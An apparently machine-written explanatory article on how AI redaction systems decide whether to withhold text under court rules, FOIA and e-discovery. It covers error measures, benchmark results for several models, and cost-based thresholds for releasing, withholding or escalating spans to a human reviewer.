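# How an AI redaction system should act when it is unsure whether to withhold

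## What a redaction system decides, and its two kinds of error

Redaction means removing or concealing part of a document so that its holder can release the rest. Courts, government agencies and companies still do this mostly by hand, with people reading each page and marking victims' names, identity numbers, legal advice and whatever else the law protects. The US federal government alone receives around 800,000 freedom-of-information requests a year, according to *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020). UK authorities received 70,475 in 2023, a third more than the year before, according to *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (Chen, 2025).

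An AI redaction system takes over part of this reading, though only one of the 44 UK public authorities that Chen asked was using AI tools for the job. The system works on spans, which are stretches of text ranging from a single word to a paragraph. It can release a span, withhold it, or refer it to a human reviewer. The hard cases are the spans where the system is unsure which of these is right.

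A short invented email shows what is at stake. An official at a federal education agency writes to her superior:

> Maya Ortega, born March 14, 2011, has appealed our refusal of her grant. I recommend that we raise the income limit to $50,000 before the budget goes out. The present limit of $42,000 is on our website.

Suppose a journalist requests this email under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A correct redaction removes Maya's name, her birth date and the recommendation, which concerns a decision the agency has not yet made. Everything else stays. If the system leaves in the birth date, it makes a miss (a false negative), which means releasing a span it should have withheld. If it blacks out the sentence about the website, it makes an over-redaction (a false positive), which means withholding a span it should have released. One document can contain both errors. Withholding the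 whole email would prevent misses, but it would hide a number that anyone can look up.

Redaction has six steps. The system first finds candidate spans, here perhaps the name, the two dollar amounts, the date and the recommendation. It scores each one, usually with a probability that the span needs withholding, and uses the score to decide what to do with the span. It then conceals the withheld spans by deleting their characters from the file, because readers can still copy live text under a black box. The agency releases the document, and afterward someone audits a sample of the results for errors. Early failures are hard to repair later. A span that the system never finds gets no score, so caution at the decision step can't protect it.

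### Three settings, and a duty in both directions

Anyone who files a paper in a US federal civil case must remove or shorten certain identifiers. Civil Rule 5.2, as posted on PACER, the federal courts' online records service, allows a filing to include only the last four digits of a Social Security, taxpayer or financial-account number, only the year of a birth date, and only the initials of a person known to be a minor. The filer is responsible for this, and the court clerk does not have to check. The Northern District of California's notice to filers, *Privacy Protections Under the Federal Rules*, warns that whatever the filer leaves in goes online. A filer also can't simply hide more to be safe, because sealing a document takes a judge's order. ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026) describes the law on sealing as strict, "at least on paper", because in most federal circuits the party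 must show a compelling interest in secrecy and the judge must give reasons.

Under FOIA, federal agency records are presumed open, subject to nine narrowly construed exemptions. Even where an exemption applies, the statute (text on GovInfo) requires the agency to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of the record, meaning whatever it can sensibly separate from the exempt part. The agency must also generally mark how much it deleted and under which exemption. In practice, according to Baron and colleagues, first-level reviewers who are short of time often decide document by document, and paragraph-by-paragraph review happens only on appeal.

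Since 2016 the statute has also contained a "foreseeable harm" test. Training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2024) say that an agency should first ask whether a record or a portion of it falls within an exemption, and if so, whether disclosure would foreseeably harm the interest that the exemption protects. Embarrassment or speculative fear is not enough. The test may not apply to every exemption; *Foreseeable Harm* (Holzerland and Mulvey, 2023) cites a Senate report suggesting that it excludes several, including personal privacy. On that reading, the agency need only decide whether releasing Maya's name would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", the wording of Exemption 6. The recommendation must first qualify for the deliberative process privilege under Exemption 5, which covers text that is both predecisional and deliberative. *To Redact,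 or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) defines these terms to mean that the author wrote before a final decision, to assist the person making it, and gave a personal view rather than established policy. The agency must then also foresee harm from disclosing the recommendation. British and Dutch law have comparable, though not identical, protections for policy advice.

In e-discovery, the search, review and handover of electronic documents in a lawsuit, the recipient is an opponent. Under Federal Civil Rules 26 and 34, a party must hand over responsive documents, those relevant to the other side's request, unless they are privileged. Privilege is a legal right to withhold a communication, such as a client's exchange with a lawyer. A party that claims privilege must describe what it withheld in enough detail for the opponent to contest the claim. A miss can give the opponent a lawyer's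 candid advice, even if the party may later ask for it back. A party that makes the opposite error, withholding responsive material without grounds, risks court sanctions. Exemption 5 of FOIA borrows from this setting, since it covers internal memoranda that an opponent in litigation with the agency could not obtain.

The email about Maya therefore has no single correct redaction. If her family sues the agency, the right treatment of the same four spans depends on where the document is going.

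| Span | Court filing (Rule 5.2) | FOIA release | E-discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya Ortega | Shorten to "M.O." | Withhold for privacy | Usually hand over, often under a confidentiality order |
| March 14, 2011 | Shorten to "2011" | Withhold for privacy | Usually hand over, often under a confidentiality order |
| The recommendation | Leave in, unless a judge orders otherwise | Withhold if the privilege applies and the agency foresees harm | Withhold if the agency can sustain a claim of privilege |
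| The published limit | Leave in | Release | Hand over if responsive |

The requirements in the court column also depend on the type of filing and the state. Rule 5.2 exempts the record of an agency proceeding, so if the agency files the email as part of the official record of the grant appeal, the rule does not require the agency to shorten Maya's name. Florida's *Rule 2.425. Minimization of the Filing of Sensitive Information* permits no part of a Social Security number, while the federal rule permits four digits. Alabama modeled its rule on the federal one but dropped the provisions on birth dates and minors' names, according to the committee comments in *Chapter 3 · Pleadings and Motions*.

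The federal rule may change as well. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would require removing every digit of Social Security and taxpayer numbers and replacing minors' initials with pseudonyms, and would state that the rule covers exhibits and attachments. The drafters concluded that even partial numbers help identity thieves. The Justice Department had told them that people who exploit children sometimes track court filings to identify victims. The changes could take effect on December 1, 2028 at the earliest. A system that uses the same fixed list of sensitive items in every court will make errors however well it reads the documents.

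### Counting the errors

In a larger example, an agency gives a system 10,000 spans, 100 of which need withholding. The system withholds 120 spans, 90 of them correctly.

| | Should withhold | Should release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System withheld | 90 | 30 (over-redactions) | 120 |
| System released | 10 (misses) | 9,870 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of spans needing protection that the system withholds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of withheld spans that needed withholding, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Prevalence is the share of all spans that need withholding, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Poor precision harms readers of the released file, because a quarter of the redactions cover text they should be able to read. When recall is poor, the people harmed are those whose details are now public, perhaps ten of them in this example.

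Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 9,960 out of 10,000, or 99.6%. It is a poor measure of the system's performance here because 9,900 of the 10,000 spans were harmless. A program that released every span without reading any would have 99.0% accuracy and zero recall. The system's ten misses lower its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Recall on its own is just as easy to satisfy. Baron and colleagues used a baseline rule that treats every paragraph as exempt, so it always has perfect recall. In the example above, that rule would have a precision of 1%, and the agency would release nothing. A vendor who quotes only one of the two figures leaves out half of what the law requires. How much precision to trade for recall is a separate question, because the two errors seldom do equal harm.

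A system's precision falls as prevalence falls, even if the system itself does not change. The system in the table wrongly withholds 30 of 9,900 harmless spans, about 0.3%. If only 10 spans in 10,000 needed withholding and its error rates stayed the same, it would find 9 of the 10 and still black out about 30 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 75% to roughly 23%. Test collections tend to have a much higher share of spans that need withholding. Larooij and Graus tested their models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House files, of which 29% were labelled as protected deliberation. Baron and colleagues had picked most of the underlying files because those files held a reasonable amount of such material. A precision figure from a collection like this one will overstate how precise a system will be on ordinary correspondence.

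### Two sources of doubt

A system can be unsure about a span because the text is hard to read or could refer to more than one thing. Suppose the email had read "Maya Ortega, 3/14/11". The numbers could be a birth date or the date of a letter. Maya could be the student or the student's mother, and under Rule 5.2 a filer shortens a name only if they know it belongs to a minor. A poor scan can make a nine-digit identity number look like an invoice reference. These are questions of fact, and the attachment, the rest of the thread or the official who wrote the message can help answer them. Larooij and Graus note that the labels on their test sentences ignore the surrounding document, whereas working reviewers use it. A system that sees one sentence at a time will therefore have doubts that it could have resolved by reading the whole page.

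Some of the missing facts aren't in any document. Whether releasing the recommendation about Maya's grant would harm the agency depends on whether the budget has gone out, what officials have already said in public, and who is still arguing about it. Baron and colleagues left the foreseeable harm test out of their labeling because it depends on a reviewer's knowledge of agency policy and current events. The best the system can do is ask someone at the agency who knows.

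The other source of doubt is the rule. The system may understand every word of a span and still not know what the law requires. In a study by Baron and colleagues, two lawyers expert in FOIA independently labeled the same 447 paragraphs and disagreed on 75. Many of the disputed paragraphs were in "talking points", notes that prepare an official for a public appearance. The lawyers understood the notes, but courts had not settled whether the privilege covers them. In one 2018 ruling, the federal district court in Washington reasoned that a staff member drafting talking points needs to know that her advice will stay private even if the speaker departs from the script. In another ruling that year, the same court objected that protecting such notes would put many important public statements beyond FOIA's reach.

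This kind of disagreement also means that recall and precision depend on whose labels are used as the answer key. The first lawyer marked 166 paragraphs as exempt and the second marked 229, with 160 in common. Measured against the first lawyer's labels, the second has a recall of 96% and a precision of 70%. Measured against the second lawyer's labels, the first has a recall of 70% and a precision of 96%. A system that scores 70% recall against one expert's labels may be missing protected text, or it may be following another expert's defensible reading of the law.

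Reading more of the file does not help with doubt about the rule. Someone with authority has to choose an interpretation, write it down and have the system apply it to every similar span. The two lawyers did this on a small scale when they met and agreed on all 75 paragraphs, the first changing 60 labels and the second 15. Their labels were then consistent, but they still could not know from this how a judge would rule.

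There is some evidence that the same remedy works on AI models. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 written rules of conduct. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Telling all five to follow the same interpretive approach generally reduced disagreement on the rules that had produced the most, as did rewriting an ambiguous rule in a separate experiment. The rules were very loose (one required a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), so the rate of disagreement probably does not carry over to redaction, though the remedy is more likely to. The remedy depends on someone having written guidance for the system, and half of the UK authorities in Chen's sample replied that they held no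 formal redaction policy.

A probability alone does not show why the system is unsure. The system might give a score of 50% to both "3/14/11" and a page of talking points. To resolve the date, a person has to check one fact, and the answer will not help with the next date. The talking points require a decision from the agency's lawyers, which may settle several hundred paragraphs at once. If the system sends those paragraphs one by one to whichever reviewer is free, the reviewers will disagree much as the two lawyers did.

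## How accurately current models find what must be withheld

Redaction models follow two main designs. A token classifier gives every token in the text (a word or a piece of one) a label such as "phone number" or "nothing to withhold", from a list its developers fixed during training. A large language model can instead take a written policy along with the document, then mask the passages the policy covers or rewrite the document without them. A token classifier suits a court filing under Rule 5.2, where the list of identifiers is short. The recommendation in the email about Maya Ortega's grant fits no standard category, so finding it requires a language model or a classifier trained specifically on official advice.

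### How a token classifier works

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free token classifier small enough to run on a laptop, so users need not send unreleased documents to an outside company. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight categories: private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model scores each token on 33 labels. One label means there is nothing to withhold. The other 32 combine the eight categories with four positions, because a token can begin, continue, or end a span, or be the whole span.

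Picking the most likely label for each token separately could produce an invalid sequence, such as a name that ends without having begun, so a decoding step compares whole sequences of labels and picks the best valid one. In the card's example, "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" begins a name and "Morgan" ends it, and the software replaces both with a single placeholder. Six adjustable numbers in the decoding step control how readily the model starts, continues and closes a span. Making it start spans more readily raises recall and lowers precision without retraining. Changing the categories is harder because Privacy Filter takes no written instructions, so a new policy requires further training on labeled examples.

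OpenAI measured a token-level recall of 98.0% and precision of 94.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six languages. Precision rose to 96.8% after it discounted about 10,000 masked spans that the dataset's makers had apparently forgotten to label.

Scores on other data are much lower. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 datasets without further training. On synthetic legal questions, its recall was 81.4% and its precision 31.4%, so more than two-thirds of the spans it masked were wrong according to the dataset's labels. Some of these errors come from the labels, which cover only the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's name counts as an error. Uppala also counted a span as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly. On English financial documents, recall was 49.0%. The model found the formatted account numbers but missed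 employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which its eight categories do not clearly cover.

There is also reason to doubt the high scores. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had GPT-5 Mini relabel part of a later dataset from the makers of PII-Masking-300k, following detailed written definitions. They compared the two sets of labels for credit card, driver's license, passport, Social Security and tax numbers. In each category, 59% to 86% of the examples that either set marked as positive were positive only in the original. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. A model trained on such data may score well by learning how the dataset's makers format their invented numbers. Hsu and Berlin were promoting their own detector, and two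 other AI models used as judges backed the new labels in only about 70% of the sampled disagreements. Still, an agency shouldn't expect 98% recall on its own files until it has measured recall on them.

### Missing clues and uncommon names

Some identifiers, such as email addresses, can be recognized without context, but ten digits could be a phone number or an invoice number. OpenAI measured this difference on about 3,500 short English examples. Each had a clue before the identifier ("This is my home landline number:"), a clue after it, or no clue.

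| Recall of Privacy Filter | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

A low figure in the last column is not always a failure, since a date that nobody can connect to anything discloses little. A low figure matters more when the document does explain the date, but far away from it. In a spreadsheet, for example, the heading "Date of birth" may stand above several hundred dates. OpenAI tested a related case, in which a writer says that "marigold" will stand for her electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. The company suspects that the training data contained too few such cases.

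In a sample email in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, the model also masks a product's launch date as a private date. That would be an over-redaction in a FOIA release.

In Uppala's comparison, names were harder to find than email addresses on four of five datasets, with financial text the exception. On English customer-support messages, the F1 score was 0.975 for email addresses and 0.394 for names. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

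Privacy Filter probably misses some people's names more often than others'. OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and people referred to mainly by title, and that it may perform worse on names that were rare in its training data. The model card gives no miss rates for different kinds of name, so the nearest evidence is the difference between languages. When a clue came before the identifier, recall across all categories was 95.6% in English and between 71.5% and 82.1% in eleven other languages. Uppala tested names alone in encyclopedia-style text and found F1 scores of 0.40 in English, 0.05 in Italian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. These scores are lower than they would be on private letters, because such text is full of public figures, whom Privacy Filter is meant to leave visible. That doesn't obviously explain why the Italian score was so much lower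 than the English one. An agency that measures only average recall could miss one community's names several times as often as everyone else's without noticing.

According to the card, the model sometimes over-redacts, masking public entities, places and even common nouns when the context is ambiguous. A building's name can contain a person's name, as the John Hancock Center's does.

Language models can also do this work. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 1,000 held-out examples from the same family of synthetic datasets, having them reproduce each text with placeholders in place of the identifiers. The best model, which the paper calls DeepSeek-Q1, had a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 98.1% after training on redaction instructions. BERT, a much older and smaller type of token classifier, had 90.7% and 98.2%. At these rates, each model would miss 18 or 19 of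 every 1,000 identifiers, but the language model would wrongly mask about 27 other spans and BERT about 101. GPT-4, though larger, had a recall of only 90.0% when working from retrieved examples without extra training.

Reproducing the text creates a new kind of error. One model turned "Thank you for your interest" into a sentence ending with a masked name, though the original contained no name. Several figures in Garza and colleagues' paper differ between its tables and its text, so gaps of about a percentage point mean little.

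### Redacting to a written policy

Much of what an agency or company must withhold has no fixed form. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested language models on such material. It uses 514 real texts with sensitive content: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. A language model and two human annotators broke the texts down into 8,053 propositions, which are single facts that a reader could infer. In one email, an Enron employee asks for help financing an apartment complex, and the propositions include the number of apartments and his wish to avoid personally guaranteeing the loan. The benchmark also includes 187 policies. One covers only instructors' names, while another covers all strategic business, financial, operational, legal and diplomatic information.

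The model under test receives a text and a policy and returns a redacted version. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judges whether a reader could still infer each proposition. The judge's error rate was 1.45% on facts that were present and 2.62% on facts that the researchers had removed. "Security" is the share of sensitive propositions that can no longer be inferred, which is recall as defined earlier. "Utility" is the share of harmless propositions that can still be inferred. The paper reverses the usual redaction labels by calling a fact that remains inferable a "positive", so its "false positive" is a sensitive fact left in the text, which is normally called a miss.

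Jeon and colleagues compared masking, in which the system deletes words and phrases that match the policy, with one or two rounds of rewriting. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of sensitive propositions that were gone afterward, and "kept" is the percentage of harmless ones that remained.

| Model | Removed, masking | Removed, one rewrite | Removed, two rewrites | Kept, masking | Kept, one rewrite | Kept, two rewrites |
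|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.5 | 51.9 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 68.2 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 56.2 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 60.1 |
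| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 35.9 | 52.2 | 60.2 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.1 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5-mini had the best removal rate. After it rewrote the text twice, readers could no longer infer 80.9% of the sensitive facts, but they also lost more than three-fifths of the harmless ones. Masking kept more of the harmless facts but removed only about 36% to 52% of the sensitive ones across all models, likely because the words around a deleted phrase often still reveal the fact.

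Rewriting has the better removal rates, but an agency could not simply release the rewritten text under FOIA, because the agency has to mark its deletions and a smooth paraphrase hides them. Rewriting can also introduce errors. Jeon and colleagues found that 150 of 4,460 statements in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no support in the original. In a lawsuit, a document with invented statements would be worse than one with black boxes. An agency could use the rewritten version as a guide to what to delete from the original, but the test does not measure how much of the gain in recall would remain.

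The models also did worse when they could not see the whole document. GPT-4.1-nano's removal rate fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it received each text piece by piece, because some passages are sensitive only in light of later ones.

All eleven of these models date from 2025. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 35 entries, including Privacy Filter, other small models, and the newest general-purpose models in any of these redaction tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 200 test documents range from tax forms and medical notes to server logs. The researchers hand-labeled some items as mandatory, meaning nobody should release them in any setting, and others as contextual, meaning the right decision depends on circumstances.

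Their measure, the R-Score, divides the number of mandatory items covered by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties for masking other text. If a system fully masks eight of a document's ten mandatory items and partly masks two harmless passages, its recall and precision are both 80%, but its R-Score is 8 / (10 + 2), or 0.67. Masking or leaving a contextual item usually doesn't affect the score, as long as any mask covers the item cleanly. The R-Score therefore leaves out most of the decisions that would make a careful reviewer hesitate.

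Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.71 and GPT-5.4 0.66. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, which is close for a model that runs on a laptop. Scores varied widely between documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.45 or less on a fifth of them, and averaged 0.77 on emails but 0.44 on server logs. The large models received only a short general instruction to redact for public release, and might do better with a policy written for the document.

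Brynjólfsson and colleagues also gave 56 of the documents to 85 people. On the 48 documents used to compare people with models, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and the participants' majority choice scored 0.77. The participants were online workers with university degrees, so the result does not show that the model outperforms trained redactors. Participants masked 89.4% of mandatory items but 47.7% of contextual ones, and they differed widely on the contextual items, with some masking nearly all of them and others hardly any.

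Newer models may well miss fewer sensitive facts, but Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only to judge the labels in their paper. Where competent people split almost evenly, there is no agreed answer for a stronger model to find, so it needs a more specific policy.

*Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes training Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, to work from such policies by applying any rule a user writes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated the training documents, redaction rules and explanations. For each redaction, the trained model also names the rule and gives a reason, which could save a reviewer time, although a language model's explanation can be plausible and wrong. The paper reports that the model redacted over 95% of the sensitive content in a hand-labeled test set, but does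 not report its precision, the size of the test set or a comparison with another system.

### Recognizing official advice

Account numbers are easier to find than advice. They have a typical form, often with a word beside them that names them, and developers can generate as many practice examples as they like. Two reviewers will nearly always agree on them. Advice can take any form, and its author may repeat it in different words across several pages, so a system that catches it once can still miss it elsewhere. A sentence's wording is also a poor guide to whether it is advice. In the White House files that Larooij and Graus used, a suggestion that the President could announce an expansion of AmeriCorps, a national service program, counts as deliberative because it proposes a decision. An estimate that 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly is also tentative, but it doesn't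 count because it proposes no decision.

Two researchers at the University of Amsterdam tested whether language models can tell protected sentences from unprotected ones. They compared Qwen3.5 9B, which runs on a single graphics card, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers, because agencies often cannot send unreleased files to an outside company. Of the 4,502 sentences in the test, 1,291 were protected.

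With the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model whether a sentence would be deliberative under Exemption 5. With a longer one, they had it consider first whether a decision was still open, then whether the sentence gave an opinion or recommendation, before answering. They also tried adding five examples from other batches that the model had gotten wrong with the simple prompt. In another version, they used a vote in which a second copy of the model saw the first one's answer and gave its own, and a third settled any disagreement. The counts below are approximations calculated from the published recall and precision.

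| System | Recall | Precision | Protected sentences missed | Other sentences withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, simple prompt | 0.458 | 0.708 | 700 | 240 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning steps and hard examples | 0.800 | 0.542 | 258 | 870 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, simple prompt with vote | 0.400 | 0.769 | 775 | 155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | 0.808 | 0.554 | 248 | 840 |
| BERT, trained on similar sentences | 0.710 | 0.730 | 374 | 340 |

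With reasoning steps and hard examples, the local model did almost as well as Gemini. It still missed a fifth of the protected sentences and withheld about 27% of the sentences that should have been released. Larooij and Graus prefer this version because they rank systems by the F2 score, which weights recall twice as heavily as precision. By using that score, they already assume that missing a protected sentence is worse than withholding one unnecessarily.

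BERT has the best balance of the two errors, but its test was easier. Karl Branting's team drew its training and test sentences from the same pool, so BERT could learn from other sentences in the documents used to test it. On the batch that was hardest for BERT, its recall was 57%, compared with 75% for the best local version.

With Qwen, a vote among several models lowered recall of protected text from 45.8% to 40.0%. On 1,538 sentences, the second model disagreed with the first and the third sided with the second. The decision changed from "withhold" to "release" in 1,087 of these cases, and 476 of those changes were wrong. Only 129 changes withheld a protected sentence that the first model would have released. The later models were good at spotting unnecessary redactions, but they also reversed many necessary ones. With Gemini, the vote made little difference. A system designer therefore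 cannot assume that a second model makes the first one safer, because the effect depends on whether the second model tends to withhold too much or too little.

The sentences come from the files of only two White House officials, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. Branting's team took the collection from Baron and colleagues and relabeled it sentence by sentence. Larooij and Graus left out one of the five batches, as Branting's team had, because only 8% of its sentences were protected. That batch may be closer to what an ordinary request would produce. If the best local version made errors at the same rates on 1,000 such sentences, it would find 64 of the 80 protected ones and wrongly withhold about 250 others. Its precision would be about 20%, so a reviewer would have to clear about four sentences for every one the agency could withhold.

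### Identifying people from what remains

A reader can sometimes identify a person even after the system has removed the name. Suppose another email in Maya's file describes the applicant as a deaf 15-year-old at the only high school on an island of 1,000 people. Rule 5.2 lists none of these details. Each fits many people, but together they may fit only Maya, and anyone on the island would recognize her. A system that scores each span separately could give each a low probability and release them all.

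People have always been able to piece clues together in this way, but it used to take time and some skill. In 2024 work cited by Jeon and colleagues, Robin Staab and co-authors found that language models could infer writers' location, age and income from texts that seemed to reveal nothing about them. Anyone can now run that kind of search over thousands of released pages.

*RedacBench* covers part of this risk, because its propositions include facts that a text only implies. For example, if someone mentions attending a meeting at a company, a proposition may be that the person works with that company. The removal rate of 80.9% therefore includes implied facts, while the recall figures for Privacy Filter and *PRvL* count only the identifiers themselves. The rate may still be too high, because the judge was GPT-4.1-mini and a more capable model could probably infer more from the same text.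 Jeon and colleagues also warn that the rate may be too low. The Enron and Clinton emails have long been public, so the judge may have memorized a redacted fact during training and wrongly count it as inferable. This is a flaw in the benchmark, but real readers may also have outside knowledge, such as from a news story or an earlier release.

Arunagiri and colleagues tested their redactions by giving the redacted documents to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and asking it to fill in the gaps. It recovered less than 10% of the removed words, but that figure may understate how much information leaked, because they counted only exact matches. A guess of "kidney disease" where the original had "renal failure" would score zero, even though it would reveal the patient's condition. None of these tests measures how often a reader can identify someone after redaction, and Brynjólfsson and colleagues leave that to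 a future version of their benchmark. High recall on names is therefore weak evidence that the people in a file are anonymous.

To catch such cases, a system has to examine the redacted document as a whole and consider whom the remaining details would fit. A small further redaction may then be enough. If the agency withholds the reference to the island, the email describes a deaf 15-year-old at some high school, which fits thousands of people. The agency could instead release the island and withhold the deafness and the age. Either choice protects Maya, and doing both would withhold more than necessary. Separate probabilities for each span cannot represent this, because whether one detail is safe to release depends on which others are released.

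## Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Suppose the email about Maya Ortega's grant had read only "Maya Ortega, 3/14/11", and the system gave the date a 5% probability of needing protection. It is probably the date of a letter, which would be harmless to release. Whether 5% is low enough to release it depends on how much worse it would be to publish a child's birth date than to hide the date of a letter.

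### Which error is worse

There are good reasons to treat a miss as worse than an unnecessary redaction. An agency can release a withheld sentence later, but it can't take back a birth date that strangers have copied. A miss also often harms someone who had no say in the release. Maya neither wrote nor requested the email, and she may not know it exists, whereas the journalist who receives too little can appeal.

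Appeals help less than they seem to, because a journalist who appeals can't see what is under a black box. It might cover a child's name, or an instruction to refuse every application from one town. Officials with something to hide benefit most from a box that nobody questions. An over-redaction can stay in an archive for decades without anyone learning that it was a mistake, whereas a missed redaction often comes to light when it hurts someone.

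Small harms also add up when a system repeats them. Suppose a collection has a million spans, 990,000 of them harmless, and a more cautious setting prevents 100 misses but withholds another 2% of the harmless spans. That 2% is 19,800 spans, or 198 for each miss prevented. An agency could defend this if the misses would have exposed victims' home addresses, but could hardly defend it if they would have exposed only office phone numbers.

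### The two-way rule

To compare the errors, someone has to put a cost on each. Let p be the probability that a span needs withholding. If the system releases the span, it makes a miss with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. If the system withholds the span, it makes an over-redaction with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_over. The expected cost of each choice, meaning its average cost over many such spans, is:

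- Release: p × C_miss
- Withhold: (1 − p) × C_over

Withholding is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_over is less than p × C_miss. Solving for p, the system should withhold when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

The same formula appears in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), which attributes the reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

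Now suppose a miss costs $2,000 and an over-redaction $50. The threshold is 50 / 2,050, or 2.4%. The date in Maya's email has a 5% chance of being something the system should withhold. Releasing it would cost $100 on average and withholding it $47.50, so the system should withhold it. An agency that uses these figures would accept up to 40 over-redactions to prevent one miss. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so costs of $200 and $5 would give the same result.

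A single pair of costs rarely suits a whole file. If an agency prices the release of an outdated policy suggestion at $100, the threshold for such suggestions rises to 33%, while a victim's address might justify a threshold well below 1%. The formula also works only if p is a true probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score that only ranks spans from least to most sensitive is not enough.

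### Adding a reviewer

A system that can ask a person has a third choice. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right and that each review costs r. The system should escalate a span whenever the cheaper of the two automatic choices has an expected cost above r. In terms of p, this means:

- Release when p is below r / C_miss
- Withhold when p is above 1 − r / C_over
- Escalate in between

The idea of rejecting a case when the expected error costs more than the rejection goes back to a paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that Chow considered only errors of equal cost. Later researchers extended the rule to unequal costs. When the costs are equal, the review band is symmetrical. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based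 on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, so the machine decides alone when the estimated probability is below 20% or above 80%.

In redaction the band is lopsided. If a review costs $5, the system should release below 0.25%, where the expected cost of a miss is 0.0025 × $2,000 = $5. It should withhold above 90%, where the expected cost of an over-redaction is 0.10 × $50 = $5. Everything from 0.25% to 90% should go to the reviewer. With some invented probabilities, the spans in Maya's email come out like this:

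| Span | p | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya Ortega | 98% | $1,960 | $1 | Withhold |
| 3/14/11 | 5% | $100 | $47.50 | Escalate for $5 |
| The recommendation | 60% | $1,200 | $20 | Escalate for $5 |
| The published limit | 0.1% | $2 | $49.95 | Release |

Without a reviewer, the system would withhold both the date and the recommendation, so the reviewer gives the journalist a chance to read text that the two-way rule would have hidden. Between 0.25% and 2.4%, the reviewer instead catches text that should be withheld but that the two-way rule would have released.

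The cost of a miss affects only the lower edge of the band, and the cost of an over-redaction affects only the upper edge.

| Miss | Over-redaction | Review | Two-way threshold | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $50 | $5 | 2.4% | 0.25% to 90% |
| $20,000 | $50 | $5 | 0.25% | 0.025% to 90% |
| $2,000 | $500 | $5 | 20% | 0.25% to 99% |
| $2,000 | $50 | $25 | 2.4% | 1.25% to 50% |
| $2,000 | $50 | $50 | 2.4% | None |
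| $2,000 | $5 | $5 | 0.25% | None |

In the last two rows the band disappears because a review costs at least as much as an over-redaction, so withholding a span never has a higher expected cost than sending it for review. If an agency assigns over-redaction a cost near zero, its system will therefore withhold spans at the slightest doubt and never send them for review.

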